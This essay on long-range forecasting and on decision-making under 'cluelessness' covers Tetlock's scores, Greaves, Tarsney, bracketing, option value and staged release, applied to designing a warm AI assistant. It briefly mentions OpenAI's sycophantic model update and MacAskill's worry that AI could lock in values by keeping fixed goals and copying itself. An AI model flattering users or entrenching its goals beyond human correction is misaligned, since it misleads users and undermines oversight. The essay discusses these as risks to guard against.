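
The researchers used the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event a probability *f*, and *x* is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

$$(f - x)^2$$

The forecasts were scored on a scale where zero is perfect and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Specialists in nuclear proliferation averaged 0.034, compared with 0.057 for other well-educated forecasters. When specialists thought a country was more likely than not to get the bomb, they were wrong 23% of the time, while the others were wrong 45% of the time. On borders, specialists did no better than the others (0.097 for specialists and 0.092 for the others), and accuracy fell about two and a half times as fast as it did for proliferation when forecasts reached further ahead.

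This is evidence that some people can foresee some things 25 years ahead, which sceptics had called impossible, but it is thin. Only three countries on the list, India, Pakistan and North Korea, became declared nuclear powers, and there were just 15 proliferation specialists across the two years. Tetlock and colleagues say that they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance, and that the period was calm. The specialists' forecasts also differed less from everyone else's over longer timespans. They put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5%, compared with 13% for the others, but over a hundred years the two groups gave 40% and 42%.

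Old forecasts about technology and society are hard to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that many are too vague to judge, and that others depend on figures nobody reliably collects any more. Some precise forecasts did well. One from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, about 3% too high. But population is unusually easy to predict, because most of the women who will have children over the next 20 years are already alive.

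Technology forecasts have done best where there was a steady trend to extend. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. A panel later judged about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications correct, but fewer than half in each of the other fields.

Recent forecasts about AI have been too cautious. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, participants estimated when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The median estimate was 2030 among AI experts and 2035 among forecasters with excellent records on other subjects. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. One contest can't show that experts underestimate everything about AI, but a designer who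 uses today's typical forecast of capabilities to plan for 2040 should allow for the possibility that AI will advance faster than predicted.

### Forecasting well-being

All these forecasts were about what would exist or happen, such as a bomb, a border, the size of a population, or a machine that can do mathematics. Designers need to know how well people will live with such a machine, and we have almost no record of how accurate long-range forecasts of that are. For example, hardly anyone in 1997 wrote down a probability that teenagers would be lonelier in 2022.

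Correctly predicting a technology's capabilities wouldn't be enough to predict how it affects people. Someone who correctly predicted in 2004 that billions of people would use social networks could still have expected those people to feel closer to their friends. The 0.085 SD decline in students' mental health depended on how people reacted to seeing each other's lives, which nobody could have predicted from trends in computing power.

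It is also hard to say when a forecast of well-being is correct. If people change what they mean by a 7 out of 10, a forecast could correctly predict life satisfaction ratings in 2056 and still be wrong about how well people's lives are going. Worse, a designer needs two forecasts, one for a world with the warm assistant and one for a world without it. Only one of those worlds will exist, so nobody will be able to check the predicted difference between them.

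Forecasters could build a record on smaller questions. Before the results of a trial of an assistant are known, they could predict its effect on loneliness after a month, and later after a year. A randomised trial compares similar groups with and without the assistant, so the forecasters' predictions of the difference could be scored. In Tetlock's data, accuracy fell more slowly over longer time spans on the subject where specialists already had an advantage in short-range forecasts. Skill at predicting the results of one-year trials would therefore be some reason to give weight to a person's ten-year forecasts, but only a weak reason to give weight to their hundred-year forecasts.

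## Deciding when distant effects cannot be known

A designer has to choose even if nobody can forecast what the choice will do in a hundred years. She could count the effects she can foresee and ignore the rest. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that this leaves out almost all of the effects. He was arguing against consequentialism, the view that only consequences make acts right or wrong, but anyone who gives consequences some weight has a version of the same problem.

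### Unknown effects that may cancel out

Lenman starts from the fact that many acts change who is born. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, he argues that the effects of such acts are so large and so hard to trace that the foreseeable ones are a tiny part of the total. Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* gives the example of someone who stops to help an old woman across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, and one of them conceives a different child that day. Everything that child and the child's descendants do is partly a result of stopping to help.

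Greaves argues that these effects don't fade over time, because the number of people whose existence depends on the act grows with each generation. We also can't expect the good effects to cancel the bad ones, because the imbalance between them tends to grow with the number of effects. If each effect is worth +1 or −1 on the toss of a coin, the typical distance of the total from zero is about 8 after 100 tosses and about 80 after 10,000. The unknown effects will almost certainly be bigger than the benefit to the old woman, and there is about a 50% chance that they are bad on balance.

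Greaves nevertheless thinks the helper has no reason to worry. Helping might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might walking on, in exactly the same ways. If the two possibilities are equally likely, they add nothing to the difference in expected value (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) between helping and walking on. The unknown effects therefore cancel in the calculation, though they won't cancel in fact, and the helper can decide based on the foreseeable benefit.

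This relies on treating possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour one over another, a principle that can lead to contradictions. If you know only that a book has a single-coloured cover, you could put the chance that it is red at one in two, because it is either red or not, or at one in however many colours there are. Greaves accepts that the principle fails in this case, but argues that some restricted version must be true, since we need one even to interpret medical trials. That seems right, and it answers the worry about the old woman.

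### Reasons on both sides

Other cases lack this symmetry. Charity evaluators recommend insecticide-treated bed nets because they cheaply prevent young children from dying of malaria. But saving children also affects population size, and there are serious arguments on both sides about whether a larger population is good. The total effect on other people may be larger than the benefit to the children. Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" for cases like this, where we have reasons to expect the distant effects of one option to be better, different reasons to expect them to be worse, and no agreed way to weigh them.

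A warm assistant looks like a complex case. It might make shy people more confident, and they might pass that confidence on to their children. Or it might gradually weaken people's habit of asking friends for help. Unlike the two stories about the dictator, these possibilities aren't symmetrical, so giving each a 50% chance would be a guess. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) rejects Greaves's distinction and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

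Greaves is unsure how serious the problem is. People choosing a degree, or deciding whether to have a child or give up caffeine, face good arguments on both sides and have no standard way to weigh them, yet most manage to decide. She suggests that the discomfort donors feel may have another source.

### Imprecise probabilities

A traditional decision theorist would tell the designer to settle on a single probability and calculate each option's expected value. Many philosophers think she would then be claiming more knowledge than she has. They represent her beliefs with a set of probabilities, such as every value from 30% to 80%, and say that one option is better only if it does at least as well on every probability in the set and better on some.

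Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, work through a donation that could either save a child from malaria, worth 10, or grant a wish to a sick child, worth 1. Future people get −100 if the world runs out of resources and 50 if it doesn't. The chance of running out is 30% if the money goes to the wish, but anywhere from 30% to 80% if it goes to the nets, because of population growth. Writing *p* for that uncertain chance, the expected values are

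$$\text{wish} = 1 + 0.3(-100) + 0.7(50) = 6$$

$$\text{nets} = 10 + p(-100) + (1-p)(50) = 60 - 150p$$

The nets are worth 15 at one end of the range and −60 at the other. They are better than the wish if *p* is below 36% and worse if it is above, so neither option is better across the whole range.

They aren't equally good either. If they were, a small bonus for one would make it better than the other. But adding 1 to the value of the wish raises it to 7, which is still between −60 and 15, so the options remain unranked.

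The most common rule for unranked options, called maximality, lets someone choose any option that no other option beats, so she may fund the wish. Mogensen (2019) argues in *Maximal cluelessness* that this rule is hard to square with many of the priorities recommended by effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time. Greaves objects that permission to pick either option makes a troubling decision look like a choice between two identical bales of hay. She finds it more promising to say that it is indeterminate which options are permissible. That may describe the discomfort better, but it helps the designer even less.

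David Thorstad and Mogensen have criticised this way of modelling cluelessness, partly because its decision rules permit too many choices. Kollin and colleagues reply that the inconvenience of these rules isn't evidence that our beliefs are precise. They have a point, though a designer whose rule permits almost any choice has reason to look for a better one.

### How long a benefit lasts

Another way to doubt distant effects is to say that they probably won't last. Suppose a change is worth one unit a year, and every year there is a chance *h* that something wipes it out. Its expected total is

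$$1 + (1-h) + (1-h)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{h}$$

The total is about 100 with a 1% yearly chance and about 1,000 with a 0.1% chance. The estimate depends on a number that nobody can observe, since telling 1% from 0.1% would require records of many similar changes over centuries.

Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* builds a more detailed model of this kind. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future. Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Global health programmes would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on preventing extinction would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion, a deliberately pessimistic figure. But the benefit could last as long as civilisation does.

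His *h* includes good events as well as disasters. If another intelligent species would have replaced us anyway, saving humanity makes less difference after that species arrives. Similarly, if an AI company trains its assistant to encourage friendships, a later model might drop the feature, or every rival might have introduced it within a few years anyway. If there is a 20% chance each year that one of these happens, the expected total is only 5.

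In Tarsney's model, preventing extinction beats global health only if the yearly chance of a nullifying event is below about 1 in 83 million if humanity stays on Earth, or about 1 in 7,400 if people settle other stars. The number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, so making the yearly chance ten times smaller can make the benefit ten thousand times larger. Under more optimistic assumptions, where the $1 million buys a 1-in-10-billion improvement and the future solar system holds a hundred times as much well-being as Earth does today, a yearly chance of 1 in 170 is low enough even if people never settle other stars.

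Averaging over uncertainty about the rate favours the far future. If 1% and 0.1% are equally likely, the expected total is 550, the average of 100 and 1,000. Adding a 1-in-100 chance that the rate is one in a million contributes about 10,000, nearly twenty times as much as the rest. Tarsney finds the same pattern in his model. The case for longtermism looks strong if we are willing to act on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, which many people regard as fanatical, and much weaker otherwise.

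Thorstad has argued against a common reason for expecting low rates, that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer afterwards. Tarsney doesn't rely on that assumption, but he does assume that we have precise probabilities, that we know which outcome we want, and that our efforts make it at least slightly more likely. The last two assumptions are plausible for extinction but much less clear for a warm assistant, because a low *h* makes a change last whether it is good or bad.

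### Possibilities nobody has thought of

We may be unable to think of some distant effects, let alone estimate their probabilities. In 1960, someone assessing the effects of computers might have asked about jobs and privacy, but probably not about teenagers comparing themselves with strangers' photographs. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that we can't conceive of many of the futures that matter. A probability range covers only the possibilities we have thought of, and a single missing one could reverse the result. He concludes that we have no impartial reason, meaning one that counts all consequences for everyone, to prefer any action to another.

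In June 2026 he published *Cluelessness*, which summarizes the argument and its critics. In *Announcing*, Tremlett and Aldred (2026) launched an essay competition to find the argument's flaws. In the comments, DiGiovanni said that choosing one precise number over many others for no reason is arbitrary. A reader called Arepo objected that precise estimates work well for short-term decisions and that no principle separates the short term from the long term.

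Arepo overlooks that weather forecasters guess well because they keep finding out whether they were right, while someone forecasting 2126 will find out too late to improve. But DiGiovanni's conclusion goes far beyond distrusting such forecasts. We can't avoid that conclusion by giving up consequentialism. One of the competition's judges pointed out that under any plausible morality we should save two drowning children rather than one, other things being equal, so its defenders must also explain why unknown effects don't undermine that.

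The competition drew 76 essays, and none changed the judges' minds much. This is only weak evidence that the argument is sound, because DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, and the other two had also written about cluelessness.

### Setting aside what we are clueless about

The natural response is to save the two children and ignore any effects on the 22nd century. Kollin and colleagues try to turn this into a theory called bracketing. In its "bottom-up" version, we set aside everyone for whom we can't say which option is better, then add up the effects on everyone else. In the donation case, that should mean setting aside future people and choosing the nets, by 10 to 1.

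The published numbers don't quite give that result. The nets never reduce the chance of running out of resources below 30%, so they are never better for future people, and we wouldn't set those people aside. If the range were 20% to 80%, we would be clueless about how the nets affect future people, so we would set those people aside and choose the nets.

Bottom-up bracketing can also recommend an option that is certain to be worse. Suppose that under some policy Ann loses 1 point, and either Ben or Cara gains 3 points while the other loses 1, but we have no idea which of them will gain. The net gain is 1 point either way. But we can't say whether the policy is good for Ben, or whether it is good for Cara, so we set both aside and reject the policy because Ann loses.

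Kollin and colleagues prefer a "top-down" version, which looks for the largest groups about which we aren't clueless. Here the largest such group is all three people, so this version accepts the policy. Both versions can still rank options in a circle, like the majorities who preferred a different style of assistant whichever one they had. Someone who follows such a ranking might pay to swap one option for the next until she was back where she started, with less money. Kollin and colleagues extend their theory to sequences of choices in a way they say prevents this. The bottom-up version also has defenders, including the pseudonymous Impartial Partially (2026) in the competition entry *Bottom-Up Bracketing*.

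Bracketing generally favours helping people now, but it doesn't treat distance in time as a reason to ignore anyone. A designer who knew that a data centre would poison a river for two centuries would have to count the harm to every generation, but she could set aside an AI assistant's effect on friendship in 2126 if she couldn't tell whether it would be good or bad. A company could benefit from claiming that it can't predict the harms it might cause, so it shouldn't be the only judge of whether they can be predicted.

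### Waiting to learn

Some decisions can wait until more evidence arrives. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that ignoring this makes irreversible projects look better than they are. Their example was wild land, which a government can develop later but can't easily restore. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value."

Suppose that releasing an AI system is irreversible, with a 60% chance of a gain of 100 and a 40% chance of a loss of 120. Releasing it now has an expected value of

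$$0.6 \times 100 - 0.4 \times 120 = 12$$

That is positive, so a designer who thinks it is now or never should go ahead. If she can instead wait to learn which outcome she would get, at the cost of a tenth of the gain, she releases the system only if it is good:

$$0.6 \times 90 + 0.4 \times 0 = 54$$

Waiting is better unless the delay destroys more than 80% of the gain. Imperfect evidence can still justify waiting. If it identifies the outcome correctly 80% of the time, waiting is worth about 34, and waiting is better as long as the evidence is right more than about 59% of the time.

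But if the company waits a year without studying anything, it loses a tenth of the gain and learns nothing. The effects of growing up with an AI companion might take twenty years to appear, and no one could learn them if no child had one. Option value is therefore a reason to delay only when the designer can say what she expects to learn, by when, and which results would make her cancel the release.

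### Releasing a system in stages

Staged release can produce evidence that waiting can't. Suppose the company first gives the system to a tenth of its users, and the others wait. If the system is good, the first group gains 10 and the others later gain 81 instead of 90. If it is bad, the company stops, having caused a loss of 12 instead of 120. The expected value is

$$0.6 \times 91 - 0.4 \times 12 \approx 50$$

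This is slightly less than waiting for free evidence, but about four times as good as releasing the system to everyone at once.

The calculation assumes that the first stage reveals the harm and that the company can contain it. A small test may miss harms that appear only when everyone has the product, which is a reason to start with whole towns. The company also has to measure the right things. OpenAI tested its sycophantic update on a small group of users before release, but was reassured because they seemed to like it. Withdrawing a product can also hurt people who rely on it, as the complaints about losing GPT-4o's friendlier manner suggest. A company would find it harder to explain away a bad result if it fixed its stopping rule in advance, including a limit on harm to people who aren't users.

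### Choosing a design that does acceptably in several futures

Sometimes a designer can choose something that works reasonably well whichever scenario occurs. The table gives invented values for three designs in two possible futures.

| Design | AI company adds to friendships | AI company replaces friendships | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warm, with no limits | 100 | −120 | 125 |
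| Warm, but encourages contact with other people | 60 | −20 | 40 |
| Reserved | 10 | 5 | 90 |

Regret is the gap between a design's result and the best result available in the same future. The middle design is not the best in either future, but its largest regret is smaller than any other design's. A designer who cared only about the worst case would choose the reserved design, giving up a large benefit in one future to avoid a modest loss in the other.

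Even imprecise probabilities can still help here. The middle design has the highest expected value whenever the chance that AI adds to friendships is between about 33% and 71%. If the designer's whole range falls within those limits, say from 40% to 70%, she doesn't need the exact number. Her uncertainty leaves the best design unclear only if her range crosses one of those limits, where a different design becomes best.

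A choice is robust only across the futures on the list, though, and DiGiovanni argues that the list is incomplete. Also, nobody has shown that encouraging contact with other people works as this table assumes. The method is most useful for showing a designer which uncertainties affect her choice, so that she can study those first.

### Value lock-in and the long reflection

Value lock-in happens when one set of values becomes so entrenched that later generations can't change it. The philosopher William MacAskill warns in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that AI could cause this, because a system can keep the same goals indefinitely and copy itself, and whoever controls it could use it to enforce their values. Values could also become entrenched to a lesser degree without anyone enforcing them, if assistants trained on today's ratings influence how children think and those children's ratings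 then train the next assistants.

In Tarsney's terms, lock-in brings the yearly chance of change close to zero, so a mistake could last as long as civilisation. He notes that someone who knew which institutions or values were about to become fixed could influence them beforehand, but that we may not understand societies well enough to identify them. If so, keeping values open to revision seems wiser than trying to lock in good ones. Developers could set dates for reviewing an assistant's principles, avoid giving it power that people can't take back, and let different communities use assistants with different values.

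In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposed doing this for all of humanity. People would first reduce the risk of extinction to a very low level, then take as long as they needed to work out what kind of future was best before doing anything irreversible, such as settling the galaxy. Ord and MacAskill call this period the long reflection. MacAskill doubts that it will happen in full but treats it as an ideal to approximate.

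His more recent work relies less on a single long pause. In the *Better Futures* essays of 2025, he argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives may matter as much as survival itself. He has since used the word "viatopia" for a state of society from which people would be likely to reach a very good future, even without knowing in advance what it looks like. Such a society would keep catastrophic risks low, keep many moral views alive, and make major decisions carefully. This is more practical because a government can protect dissent this year without pausing anything. But cluelessness applies here too. Tremlett had confidently written that we can make the future better by preventing catastrophes or by improving the futures where we survive, but DiGiovanni's argument made him wonder whether we know how to do either, so he helped set up the competition.

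Delay can also harm living people. About 60 million people die every year, and AI that speeds up medical research might save some of them. The option-value calculation combines everyone's gains and losses into one total, so it doesn't show who bears the losses. People who die while others collect evidence can't benefit from it, and those who do benefit may not have been born yet. A rushed release could kill people too, so this objection isn't decisive, but those who recommend waiting should say who would be harmed by it. They also have more reason to delay a persuasive AI companion than a tool for finding drugs.

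People dispute the value of keeping options open. Hardly anyone wants future generations to remain free to bring back slavery, and constitutions protect some rights by making them hard to remove. Someone who is certain of her religion may see a long reflection as centuries of encouraging error. Supporters of keeping options open can reply that people who disagree about almost everything still have a common interest in not losing permanently to someone else. That is a good argument for anyone who might lose, but it won't persuade a group that expects to win.

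Finally, someone has to enforce the wait. In the game where players shared a pool with later generations, restraint usually lasted only if the vote bound everyone, and one country that kept building AI could make a worldwide pause pointless. But an authority strong enough to stop every country might never give up its power, as the economist Robin Hanson objected to the long reflection in 2021. MacAskill recognises this tension and accepts that we may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in.

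A company faces a smaller version of the problem when it delays a product. If it alone decides when the evidence is good enough, it can end the delay as soon as a rival launches something similar. An outside body could hold the company to the conditions it set at the start, but that body would need access to the results and the power to block the release. It would also need a deadline, because officials who are blamed for a harmful release but get no credit for a useful one have an incentive to keep asking for more studies.
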